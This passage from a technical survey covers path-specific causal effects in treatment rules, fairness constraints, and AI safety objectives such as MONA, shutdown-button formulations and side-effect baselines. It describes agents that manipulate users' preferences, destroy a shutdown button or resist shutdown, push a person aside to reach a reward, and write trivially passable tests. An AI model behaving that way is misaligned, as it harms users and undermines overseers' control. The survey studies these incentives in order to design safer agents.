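E[Y(d(C), M(a'))] = Σ_c Σ_m E[Y | A = d(c), m, c] P(m | A = a', c) P(c)

This is the mediation formula with the treatment assigned by the rule in place of a fixed treatment, and it needs the same assumptions. With several decisions, hidden traits may affect a patient's health at every visit, as long as they don't directly affect the choice of drug or the mediators.

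A rule can be harder to evaluate than a fixed treatment. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) gives a general identification algorithm and shows that it succeeds in strictly fewer cases for rules than for edge interventions. This is because a rule uses C, so C must stay in the graph, where it can create a recanting district, as it did for frequent clinic visitors.

One estimation method adapts Q-learning, which works backwards from the last decision. A regression predicts the outcome of each drug given a patient's history, and the rule picks the drug with the best predicted outcome. The method then repeats this for the previous decision, assuming the later choice will be the best one. To hold adherence at the reference level, it weights each patient by P(m | a', history) / P(m | A, history). In the table above, adherent patients on the new drug would get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8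 and non-adherent patients on it 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the weighted group has the same 90% adherence as patients on the reference drug.

Nabi and colleagues used records of more than 50,000 previously untreated patients from the Nigerian programme. The main analysis held toxicity and adherence at reference levels. The outcome was the logarithm of the CD4 count, measured after six months for one decision and after one year for two decisions.

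| Method | Decisions | Path-specific rule (95% confidence interval) | Rule for the total effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-formula | Two | 6.89 (5.76–7.10) | 6.79 (5.68–6.90) |
| Q-learning | Two | 7.34 (6.10–7.55) | 6.89 (5.82–7.12) |
| Search over CD4 thresholds | One | 5.58 (5.54–5.62) | 5.56 (5.55–5.58) |
| G-estimation, which models only the difference a drug makes | One | 5.62 (5.50–5.67) | 5.79 (5.59–6.04) |

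Under the treatments patients actually received, the averages were 5.64 for two decisions and 5.54 for one. Nabi and colleagues conclude that rules for the direct effect lead to better outcomes than rules for the total effect. The table only weakly supports this, because the intervals overlap and the last row shows the opposite. The two columns also assume different conditions, since the path-specific figures use reference levels of toxicity and adherence. With patients' real toxicity and adherence, no rule can do better than the one that is truly best for the total effect. The largest figure, 7.34, corresponds to a CD4 count of about 1,540, compared with about 280 under the treatments patients received. That is just above the normal range of 500 to 1,500, so the regressions were probably extrapolating.

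The two aims can lead to different treatment. In the threshold search, one group of drugs goes to patients whose starting count is below 550 if only the direct effect matters, but below 250 if the total effect matters.

Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, extend these rules to several mediators, with one held at its reference level, and subtract a penalty for harms such as side effects. Although they use interventional effects, they must still assume that the treatment's effect along the other paths does not depend on the value the held mediator would have under the reference treatment. They call this a strong assumption, best suited to a mediator only weakly related to the others.

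Dolmatov and colleagues test the path-specific rule only in simulations. In their application to 311,474 kidney transplants, they choose between donors with and without hepatitis C by the total effect on survival. Almost none of that effect ran through rejection of the kidney. For 31 percent of patients, the interval for the total effect included zero. They suggest that more patients could have received infected kidneys without harming overall survival, but an interval that includes zero may also include serious harm.

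### Limiting the effect of a sensitive trait

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect of a sensitive trait along forbidden paths. Which paths to forbid depends on the case. A strength test may be a fair reason for hiring fewer women in construction but not in accounting.

They give an example of why a causal effect measures discrimination better than a difference in hiring rates does. In an invented group of applicants, employers hire 6 percent of people with a criminal conviction and 5 percent of people without one, so there seems to be no discrimination. But nearly all those with convictions are men, whom these employers prefer. If convictions were assigned at random, employers would hire 3.5 percent of people with one and 12.5 percent of people without.

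To remove a forbidden effect, Nabi and Shpitser replace the data distribution p with the closest distribution that satisfies the constraint, which they call a "fair world":

p* = the q that minimizes Σ p log(p/q), subject to −τ ≤ effect under q ≤ τ

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q is from p. With a finite sample, the analyst finds p* by maximizing the likelihood under the constraint. New applicants still come from the unfair world, so the method ignores their recorded values for any variable whose distribution it has changed and averages over the fair distribution instead.

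Nabi and Shpitser tried this on data about COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and on Adult, a standard dataset of 48,842 people and their incomes. In both cases they limited the forbidden effect to an odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05.

| Prediction | Forbidden paths | Effect before, odds ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending within two years (COMPAS data) | Directly from race | 1.3 | 67.8% | 66.4% |
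| Income above $50,000 (Adult data) | From gender, directly or through marital status | 3.16 | 82% | 72% |

Leaving race out of the COMPAS model lowered accuracy further, to 64.0 percent. On the Adult data, the constrained model is less accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, since about 76 percent of people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less. Much of the lost accuracy probably comes from averaging over education and occupation, even though the constraint allows gender to act through both.

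Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser's *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) applies the same idea to decisions. Its example is a child-abuse hotline that must decide which calls to follow up with a visit (D). The constraints allow race (A) to affect the decision and what happens to the child (Y) only through relevant features of the household (M). Nabi and colleagues change only the distributions of A and M, then look for the best rule in the resulting fair world, without using a family's recorded A or M.

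According to a theorem in the paper, the constraints will then hold for any decision rule and any outcome mechanism. This is too strong, because if screeners followed up every call about a Black family and no others, race would affect the decision directly, whatever the distributions of A and M. The learned rule avoids this because it does not use the recorded race. But it cannot remove discrimination that bypasses the decision, such as a court being quicker to separate Black families.

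In simulated data with two decisions, the existing decisions gave an average outcome of 4.82.

| Method | Best unconstrained rule | Best fair rule |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 7.219 | 6.104 |
| Search over a class of rules | 7.622 | 6.272 |

The fair rules kept slightly more than half of the improvement. A second test used 5,278 COMPAS defendants and treated a high risk score as a decision to jail. Each release without a new offence counted as +1, each jailing as −1 and each release followed by a new offence as −θ. With these values, it is best to jail anyone whose probability of reoffending exceeds 2/(1 + θ), which is 67 percent for θ = 2 and 50 percent for θ = 3. For most values of θ, the fair rule narrowed the racial gap in jailing but did not close it, partly because race could still affect decisions through prior convictions. Above θ = 3, both the fair and the unconstrained rule jailed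 more people than the existing decisions did, so the number jailed depends on the choice of θ as well as on the constraint.

### Constraints on effects that data cannot identify

A constraint is hard to enforce if data do not determine the effect it limits. In the pair of models that no experiment can tell apart, the effect along A→L→M→Y is 1/6 in model I and 0 in model II. Suppose A is a sensitive trait, this path is forbidden, and the tolerance is 0.05. An auditor who assumes that A never raises L will calculate an effect of 0 and approve the policy. If model I is true, the effect is more than three times the tolerance, and the auditor cannot discover this from the data.

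Nabi and Shpitser suggest three responses. The first is to measure the missing variables or find proxies for them. The second is to constrain a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identifiable. This works only if the effects along those paths all have the same sign, because a direct effect of −5 points and an indirect effect of +5 would add up to zero and satisfy the constraint. The third is to use bounds. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal by Zhang, Wu and Wu to delete paths from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable, since a policy that is fair in the altered graph may not be fair in the real world.

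Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, provide a general method for bounding the effect along chosen paths among people with given recorded traits. This group can range from the whole population to people who match on every recorded trait. The method searches over all causal models that fit the graph and the data, so the bounds are sharp. It allows hidden confounders but requires the correct graph. The search also grows very quickly, since a yes-or-no decision with ten yes-or-no inputs can respond to them in 2^1024 ways.

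If the bounds are l and u, a policy is certain to satisfy the constraint only if −τ ≤ l and u ≤ τ. It certainly violates the constraint if l > τ or u < −τ. Otherwise, the data are not enough to determine whether it satisfies the constraint. Requiring the whole interval to lie within the tolerance is safe but rules out some policies that are actually fair, so the best remaining policy may have worse outcomes.

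### The objection that fair policies are worse for everyone

In 2022 Hamed Nilforoshan, Johann Gaebler, Ravi Shroff and Sharad Goel raised a more basic objection by proving that, for almost all distributions, policies that satisfy common causal definitions of fairness are dominated. In college admissions, for example, everyone who values academic preparation and is neutral or positive about diversity would prefer another policy. To satisfy one prominent definition, a college would have to admit every applicant with the same probability.

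A small example shows how this can happen. Applicants come equally from groups 0 and 1, and an employer can hire half of them. In each group, 40 percent would score high on a test whichever group they belonged to, 20 percent would score high only as members of group 0, and 40 percent would always score low. High scorers succeed in the job 80 percent of the time and low scorers 40 percent. The constraint forbids effects along all paths and applies to each combination of group and score, so the applicants in each combination must have the same average chance of being hired as they would have had in the other group.

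High scorers in group 1 would also score high in group 0, so high scorers in both groups need the same chance of being hired. But a third of the high scorers in group 0 would score low in group 1, so low scorers in group 1 need that chance too. Low scorers in group 0 would also score low in group 1, so they need it as well. The employer therefore has to hire by lottery, and 60 percent of those hired succeed. If the employer instead hired half of each group, starting with the high scorers, each group would get as many jobs as under the lottery, and 76 percent of those hired would succeed.

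One reply is to constrain the average effect instead. In this example, hiring half of each group satisfies the average constraint, so the better policy is allowed. Another reply is that the outcome may be biased. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a policy that predicts arrests more accurately is not clearly better. Nabi and Shpitser go further and argue that using information as effectively as possible can itself be discriminatory, so we should expect some loss of accuracy. People who care about how a decision is made, as well as its results, can consistently accept that loss. These replies are most convincing for a direct effect of race or for a biased outcome. They are less convincing when the forbidden path runs through a trait that actually predicts success, because the constraint can then leave the people it is meant to protect worse off.

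### Whether race and sex can be causes

All these constraints treat race or sex as something that could have been different. Holland held that a cause must be something one could manipulate, at least in principle, which excludes such traits. Nabi and Shpitser point to experiments in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under names that sounded white or Black. They also note that sex is assigned at random at conception, so confounding is not a concern. That argument does not apply to race, which children inherit from their parents, often along with wealth and a neighbourhood.

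Other critics, including Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, object to the graph itself. They argue that social roles and expectations are part of what sex is rather than effects of it, so one can't change a person's sex while holding those roles and expectations fixed. This objection has less force against a constraint on the direct path to an automated decision, which anyone can test by changing the race or sex in a file, much as researchers change the names on résumés. A constraint on the path through convictions or income is more vulnerable to the objection because it depends on what the person's life would have been like if their race or sex had been different, which changing the file can't show.

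## An agent objective that counts only approved causal routes, 2022

An artificial agent that learns from rewards will use any route that leads to them. A system that recommends articles can earn clicks by learning what its users like, but also by making their tastes easier to predict. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed scoring each action only by its effect along approved paths. The objective has the same form as the treatment rule that leaves out adherence. The agent gets credit for the effect its action would have if one mediator kept the value it would have had under a reference action.

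The paper splits the state of the environment into two parts. The delicate part, Z, such as a user's preferences or political beliefs, is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The robust part, S, is everything else, such as how often the user visits. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action A and receives a reward, and the action affects the next state. Because Z affects S, the agent could still gain reward by influencing Z even if the reward function left Z out.

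### The definition

Let a be the action under evaluation and ā a default action, which serves as the baseline. Let π be the policy that will choose all later actions, and U the return, which is the sum of the rewards. Definition 5.1 of the paper sets the path-specific objective equal to the path-specific effect on U of changing the present action from ā to a, when only chosen arrows pass on the change. To protect Z, the designer blocks all arrows into Z from S and from the agent's actions, starting at the present step. Proposition 1 states that, for any values of the noise terms,

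objective(a) = U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā)

Z(ā) is the whole future course Z would have if the agent took the default action now and followed π afterwards. The last term is the same for every a, so the agent only has to maximize the average of the first term.

Suppose a balanced article has a 50 percent chance of a click today and leaves the user's tastes unchanged, so tomorrow's article also has a 50 percent chance. A sensational article has a 40 percent chance today but changes the user's tastes, which raises tomorrow's chance to 90 percent. An ordinary agent expects 1.0 clicks from the first and 1.3 from the second, so it chooses the sensational article. With the balanced article as the default, the path-specific objective evaluates both choices using the tastes the user would have had after the balanced article. The expected clicks become 1.0 and 0.9, so an agent with this objective chooses the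 balanced article.

The formal claim is that the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z in the modified model. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive over a variable if it could earn a different return by setting that variable independently. A causal graph allows this incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the action through the variable to the return. The modified model has no such path through Z, because no arrow leads into Z from the action or from anything the action affects. Z therefore has the same values whichever action the agent considers. The agent can still take Z into account and adapt if Z changes for other reasons, but it can't improve its score by changing Z.

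In the real environment, though, the agent's actions still affect Z, and nothing in the objective discourages these side effects. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability, meaning that influence without intent is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because such beliefs already withstand pressure from many directions, but they know of no way to prove stability in general.

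### Taylor's one-step version

The idea for a single decision is older. Chris Olah thought of it and Jessica Taylor helped to formalize it, as Taylor (2016) explains in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Let B be the channel to ignore, C the outcome and d the agent's current probability distribution over actions. The value of another distribution d' is the average utility of C when

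A comes from d,  A' comes from d',  B comes from P(B | do(A)),  C comes from P(C | do(A'), do(B))

So B responds to the current distribution, and C responds to the new one. The distribution d is optimal if no other distribution d' has a higher value.

In Taylor's example, an agent that makes paperclips has a shutdown button and four possible actions:

- shut down
- press the button and then shut down
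- make 10 paperclips, which leads someone to press the button
- destroy the button and make 9 paperclips

If nobody presses the button, the utility is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, it is 10 for the first action, 5 for the second and 0 for the others. The optimal distribution is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. Somebody then presses the button half the time, so shutting down and making 10 paperclips each score 5. Destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5, so the agent has no reason to tamper with it.

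But the agent's real utility is always 0, because the button stays unpressed whenever the agent shuts down and gets pressed whenever it makes paperclips. The score of 5 pairs each action with the button state that the other action produces.

### The next state as a recanting witness

If only one step matters, and the noise terms are independent, data determine the objective:

E[U(a, Z(ā))] = Σ_s Σ_z E[U | a, s, z] P(s | a) P(z | ā)

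This stops working with more steps. Today's recommendation affects whether the user comes back tomorrow (S₁). A user who comes back clicks more and reads more articles, which shape later tastes (Z₂). The objective combines the visits that a would cause with the tastes the same user would have had after ā. So S₁ has to respond to a on the route to clicks and to ā on the route to later tastes.

That makes S₁ a recanting witness, so by Avin and colleagues' criterion, no set of experiments can determine the effect. Farquhar and colleagues state the criterion with a stray "no" that reverses its meaning, but they correctly name S₁ as an example and conclude that experiments identify the objective only for one-step effects.

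A designer can remove the witness only if the action influences Z through its own arrows rather than through S. Removing the arrows from S to Z is not enough if later actions respond to S. Suppose visiting more often has no direct effect on tastes, but the system chooses tomorrow's article based on whether the user came back, and that article affects tastes. Then S₁→A₁→Z₂ is a blocked path, and S₁ is still a witness. The later action A₁ is also a witness if it affects future visits as well as tastes.

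To avoid this, either later actions must not affect Z, or they must ignore both S and past rewards, which depend on S. They may still respond to Z, which stays at its baseline values. A fixed plan of actions would meet this requirement, but the agent would lose most of the benefit of observing its environment. Some research on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that computes its reward, assumes that Z does not affect S. This assumption does not solve the problem, which comes from the influence of S on Z.

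The problem also disappears if S has no noise, because the designer can then calculate S under both actions. Replacing Z(ā) with a constant also avoids the problem, but gives a controlled effect instead of the one in Definition 5.1.

### Two simulators of the same environment

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the objective is identifiable in simulation. The designer can calculate it in four steps:

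1. Draw all the noise for one episode.
2. Run the simulator with the default action, then π, and record Z.
3. Run it again with the candidate action and the same noise, but overwrite Z at each step with the recorded values.
4. Average the return over many episodes.

This gives a definite answer for that simulator, but another simulator with the same transition probabilities can give a different one. Suppose S is 1 with probability 2/3 under action 0, the default, and with probability 1/3 under action 1. Z then copies S. The reward is 1 unless S, Z and a fair coin are all 0. Two programmers write simulators that draw a random number u between 0 and 1:

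| | Under action 0 | Under action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator I | S = 1 if u < 2/3, otherwise 0 | S = 0 if u < 2/3, otherwise 1 |
| Simulator II | S = 1 if u < 2/3, otherwise 0 | S = 1 if u < 1/3, otherwise 0 |

The simulators differ only in the order in which the programmers listed the outcomes of action 1. They give the same results for every experiment, and they are the two models from Avin and colleagues' proof in another form.

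To score action 1, we hold Z at its value under action 0, which is 0 when u is at least 2/3. In simulator I, action 1 makes S equal to 1, so S and Z are never both 0 and the score is 1. In simulator II, S is also 0 in those cases, and the reward depends on the coin. The score is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Action 0 scores 5/6 in both simulators. An agent trained in simulator I therefore prefers action 1, and one trained in simulator II is indifferent. If action 1 also carried a penalty of 0.1, the two agents would choose different actions, because action 1 would score 0.90 in simulator I and 0.73 in simulator II, compared with 0.83 for action 0.

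A simulator can answer the question because its code specifies how the noise under one action relates to the noise under another. That relationship may be different in the real world. For the recommender, the code implicitly determines whether the users who would return after one article are the same users who would return after another. A designer could match every observed frequency without considering this.

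### Ways to pair the two worlds

Reusing the simulator's random seed is the usual way to share noise. But if the candidate action makes the program draw one extra random number, all later draws shift and no longer match the same events, so the program must assign each random number to a particular variable and time step. Even then, the result depends on how the code turns random numbers into outcomes.

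Drawing Z independently avoids that dependence. In the example, Z is 1 with probability 2/3, whatever S is. S and Z are both 0 with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 under action 1 and 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 under action 0. Action 1 scores 8/9 and action 0 scores 17/18, so the agent now prefers action 0. As with interventional effects, the independent draw changes even the score of the default action, which is 15/18 when Z copies S.

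| Method | Score of action 0 | Score of action 1 | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return, with Z free to change | 5/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Shared noise, simulator I | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared noise, simulator II | 5/6 | 5/6 | Neither |
| Independent draws | 17/18 | 8/9 | 0 |
| Bounds over all simulators | 5/6 | 5/6 to 1 | 1, or neither |

Independent draws can mislead an agent even when its action has no effect on the ignored channel. A comment on Taylor's post describes a coin toss that determines whether someone presses a button. The agent sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, which is useful only if the button is pressed, or a staple, which is useful only if it isn't. If a useful paperclip is worth 2 and a useful staple 1, an agent that follows the coin gets 1.5 on average. Taylor's formula draws the button state separately from the coin, so the expected value is 1 for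 a paperclip and 0.5 for a staple, however the coin lands. The agent therefore makes only paperclips and gets 1 on average. Another commenter found this acceptable, since the coin matters only through the button and the agent is supposed to ignore the button. The first commenter replied that an agent should be able to respond to signs of a coming shutdown without trying to influence it. Shared noise allows this, because the coin then lands the same way in both runs.

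Bounds can be computed without choosing a pairing. In the example, the probability that S is 0 under both actions is between 0 and 1/3, so the score of action 1 is between 5/6 and 1. Action 1 is therefore at least as good as action 0 in every simulator that fits the data, and a designer can choose it without knowing its exact score. If action 1 carried a penalty of 0.1, its score would be between 0.73 and 0.90, and the bounds would no longer show which action is better. A cautious designer could then compare worst cases and choose action 0.

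For longer problems, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) derived formulas for such bounds in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. They ask what would have happened in an observed episode if the agent had acted differently, which depends on the same unknown pairing. A common approach is the Gumbel-max model, which adds a particular kind of noise to the log-probability of each possible next state and picks the largest total. In one of the paper's examples, a system in state 0 could have moved to state 0, 1 or 2, and it moved to state 1. They ask where it would have gone from another starting point that leads to state 2 with probability 0.6. The Gumbel-max model gives a probability of 0.65 for state 2, but across all models that fit the data, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

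Bounds that wide are useless, and the uncertainty compounds over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. The first, counterfactual stability, is that changing the action can replace the observed outcome with another only if it makes the other more likely relative to the observed one. The second is that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely under a different action, and cannot make an outcome that was possible but did not happen more likely. In their example, these assumptions give exactly 0.6. In the example with two simulators, stability alone excludes simulator I. Action 1 makes S = 0 relatively more likely, so whenever S is 0 under action 0, it must also be 0 under action 1. Stability may be reasonable, but no experiment on the system could confirm it.

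*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which studies path effects among several agents, instead assumes noise monotonicity: the outcomes have an order, and a higher noise value never produces a lower outcome. This assumption resembles rank preservation and is enough to identify the effects. Data cannot refute it, because it is compatible with any set of transition probabilities. As *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) explains, it restricts only the counterfactuals. If there are three or more outcomes without a natural order, such as a user's favourite topics, the answer can depend on the order the analyst picks.

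Learning the simulator from data does not solve the problem either, because training fits the transition probabilities, which simulators I and II match equally well. If a neural network turns random noise into the next state, the pairing depends on the network's design and on chance in training. The probabilities are also uncertain when data are limited. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extend the bounds to cover both problems. They then look for the fewest changes of action that would have led to a better outcome under every model the bounds allow.

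Even with a wrong pairing, the agent has no incentive to control Z as long as the values used for Z do not depend on the candidate action or anything it affects. But the pairing can change which action the agent takes, and therefore that action's side effects. In simulator I, the agent chooses action 1, which halves the real frequency of Z = 1 and earns a real return of only 2/3.

### Neural networks

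Researchers who study how neural networks work can avoid this problem because they can rerun the whole computation. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that copies each shared part of a network so that every path gets its own input. Suppose a network computes h = 2x, then k = h + x, and outputs k² + k. An input of 1 gives h = 2, k = 3 and an output of 12. To find the effect of changing the input to 2 only along the path through h and then the square, we use h = 4 inside the square and h = 2 elsewhere. The output is (4 + 1)² + (2 + 1) = 28, so the effect is 16. The variable h is a recanting witness, but the network has no hidden noise, so running it on each input gives both values of h exactly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the result equals Pearl's path-specific effect.

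Interactions remain a problem even with exact calculation. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where the task is to identify which of two people receives something. One component that helps to copy the right name adds 2.58 to the model's preference for that name when the rest of the network processes an altered sentence, but only 0.29 when the rest processes the original. These are the pure and total indirect effects, and they differ because the component interacts with the rest of the network. On the same task in GPT-2 medium, the two measures ranked components very differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.15.

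### Later uses and alternatives

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the path-specific objective to simple games. In a war game, the first player's decision can mislead the second. Training removes the arrow from the first player's decision to the second's and gives the second player a fixed natural distribution of behaviour. The first player is then rewarded only for the direct effect of its decision, and it learns to be honest. Because the blocked arrow starts at the first player's decision itself, there is no recanting witness. In one case, removing a path made every policy equally good, and the agents learned nothing.

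In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) avoid nested counterfactuals. They train the agent to maximize only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The agent then has no incentive to control any later state or reward, so designers do not have to decide which parts of the state are delicate. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, while MONA led to lower measured reward but better programs.

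The drawback is that the agent learns only long-term strategies whose value an overseer can foresee. It could still try to manipulate the overseer's approval. If the overseer bases approval on simulations of everything the agent would later do, and the simulator is perfect, the agent has roughly the same incentives as in ordinary training.

Sometimes the total effect is enough. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) audits language models that play users with assigned personas. A persona should change only some of a model's answers. The paper does not claim to identify a natural path-specific effect, because the mediators are hidden and the cross-world assumptions are untestable. But if a persona should not affect an answer at all, every path from the persona to that answer is forbidden, so the total effect equals the forbidden one. The auditors can measure it by changing the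 persona, provided they are right about which answers it should affect.

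## Choosing the baseline for the blocked routes

When an analyst blocks a path, the variable at its end still needs an input, and the effect depends on which value it gets. In statistics, that value comes from a reference treatment, which is why one drug can have both a pure and a total direct effect. For an agent, it comes from a default action, policy or state. Farquhar and colleagues note that any default action gives a well-defined effect, but that some are more useful when an agent will optimize the result. A poor default changes what the agent does, whereas the harm from a poor reference treatment is a misleading report.

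### Three ways to fill in the delicate state

For an agent that must not exploit the delicate state Z, such as a user's tastes, Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines:

| Baseline | Value used for Z | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What Z would become if a trusted policy chose the actions | A simulator that can run the whole system under that policy |
| State | What Z would become under an assumed rule of drift | Knowledge of how Z tends to change naturally |
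| Fixed state | What Z is now, or was at the start | A record of Z, and reason to expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and the other two to be heuristics. The policy baseline also goes further than their formal definition, which replaces only the present action and leaves later actions to the agent's own policy.

Under any baseline, the value for Z must not depend on the candidate action or anything it affects, or the agent could again gain by influencing Z. A drift rule can easily break this condition. If tastes narrow with every visit, the rule can count the visits a user has already made but must leave out the extra visits that the candidate article would bring. In the extreme case, setting Z to the value that actually follows each action gives back the ordinary return.

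The value also must not depend on the policy the agent is still learning, because the usual proofs that training converges assume a fixed reward. Taylor's shutdown example shows what can go wrong. If the agent's current policy is to make 10 paperclips, somebody presses the button, so shutting down scores best. Once the agent switches to shutting down, nobody presses the button, so making paperclips scores best. An agent that always moved to the best-scoring action would switch back and forth forever.

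Several earlier proposals amount to a choice of baseline. Learning a model of a user's preferences and then freezing it is a fixed-state baseline. Decoupled approval gives the agent feedback on a different action from the one it took. This is a policy baseline that uses the agent's own current policy, so it does not meet the condition about learning.

### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes too long and earns only 1. The short way earns 10, but trying it does nothing while a person is standing on it. The agent can also change the delicate state, which is the person's position, by pushing the person into the river. This earns 0 and clears the path.

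| Plan | Real return | Score with the person fixed on the path | Score with the person fixed in the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short way | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Barge, then short way | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An ordinary agent barges and gets 10, while the path-specific agent, with the person fixed on the path, takes the long way and gets 1. The lower return is intentional, since the reward function leaves out something the designer cares about. If barging carried a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent would get −1 and the path-specific agent would still get 1.

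The agent can still respond to events. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the current state changes and the agent takes the short way. When the agent acts at random 10 percent of the time, it sometimes barges by accident and then uses the open path. Its average return is then 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging.

Suppose the designer instead sets the person's baseline position to be in the river, perhaps by using a default policy that barges. The objective then assigns 10 to the short way, so the agent prefers it to the long way, although the person is actually still blocking the short way. When the agent tries it, nothing happens and the agent faces the same choice again, so its return stays at 0.

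Even with this baseline, the agent has no incentive to control the person's position, because barging doesn't raise its score. But barging doesn't lower the score either. If delay isn't penalised, barging and then taking the short way ties with taking the short way at once, and an agent that chose to barge would push the person into the river. A similar tie arises with the person fixed on the path, where barging and then taking the long way also scores 1. A small penalty for each step would break both ties in favour of not barging.

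### Three baselines in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the baselines in a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks choose which article to show and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the kinds of article they see. The networks learn to predict clicks over 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst.

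Preferences are the delicate state here, but loyalty is not, because a recommender may reasonably earn it through good service. The path-specific objective changes only the score used to choose which networks to copy, calculating it from baseline preferences instead of the users' real ones. The policy baseline uses the preferences users would have after random recommendations. The state baseline slightly increases each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step. The fixed baseline keeps preferences as they were at the start.

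Across 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced preference drift by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy was about the same for all of them, and loyalty changed as fast as before. Each baseline added less than 15 percent to the training time.

Drift did not stop, however. Even a completely random recommender caused some, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift whether or not the recommender has an incentive to cause it. The simulation therefore violates the stability condition. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves the recommenders to different users at every step, reduced drift at first. But it also made the recommenders more accurate, which eventually increased drift.

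The choice of baseline may still matter despite the similar results. The assumed drift rule roughly matched how the simulated users behaved, and a designer could not count on that with real people. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) draws on psychological models in which people return to a baseline opinion after a temporary change. A state baseline built on those models would move preferences back towards where they began, while the rule in the simulation makes them steadily more extreme.

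### Inaction as a baseline

Researchers had already compared baselines for a different purpose, which was to penalize an agent for side effects. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives

reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They tested three baselines in small grid worlds.

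The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it penalizes changes that the agent did not cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal. Nobody can restore the starting state after the person eats the sushi, so the agent takes the dish off the belt first to avoid the penalty. On a scale from 0 for removing the sushi to 1 for leaving it alone, agents with this baseline scored 0 under two of the three distance measures, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

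The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another test, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so the agent keeps getting a penalty for as long as the vase is safe. Under most of the distance measures, the agent learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

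The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then receives one penalty for each change, so it has no reason to undo its work. Agents with this baseline passed both tests. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it for these reasons.

But undoing an action is sometimes right. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that accelerates a car on a road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the default outcome is hitting the pedestrian, so the agent gains nothing by braking. Vika prefers to compare with inaction from the start and to reward the agent for as long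 as the task stays done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and that many tasks have no finished state to reward. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore other harm. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

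Inaction can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car when its actions are compared with that baseline. Lindner and colleagues add that in chaotic surroundings, almost any action leads to a very different world from inaction. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, and a weak one fails to prevent real harm.

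A path-specific objective does not reward the agent for staying close to the baseline, so it gives the agent no reason to steal the sushi or put back the vase. A dangerous default is still a problem, however. If a designer treated the passengers' condition as delicate and made letting go of the wheel the default, the objective would score every manoeuvre as if the passengers had already crashed, much as the short way was scored as if it were open with the river baseline.

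### How preferences would change without the system

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes natural preference shifts as a baseline. Ideally, these are the changes that would occur if users could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can observe these changes, so Carroll and colleagues approximate them with a random recommender. They also use initial preferences, which they call a very crude baseline.

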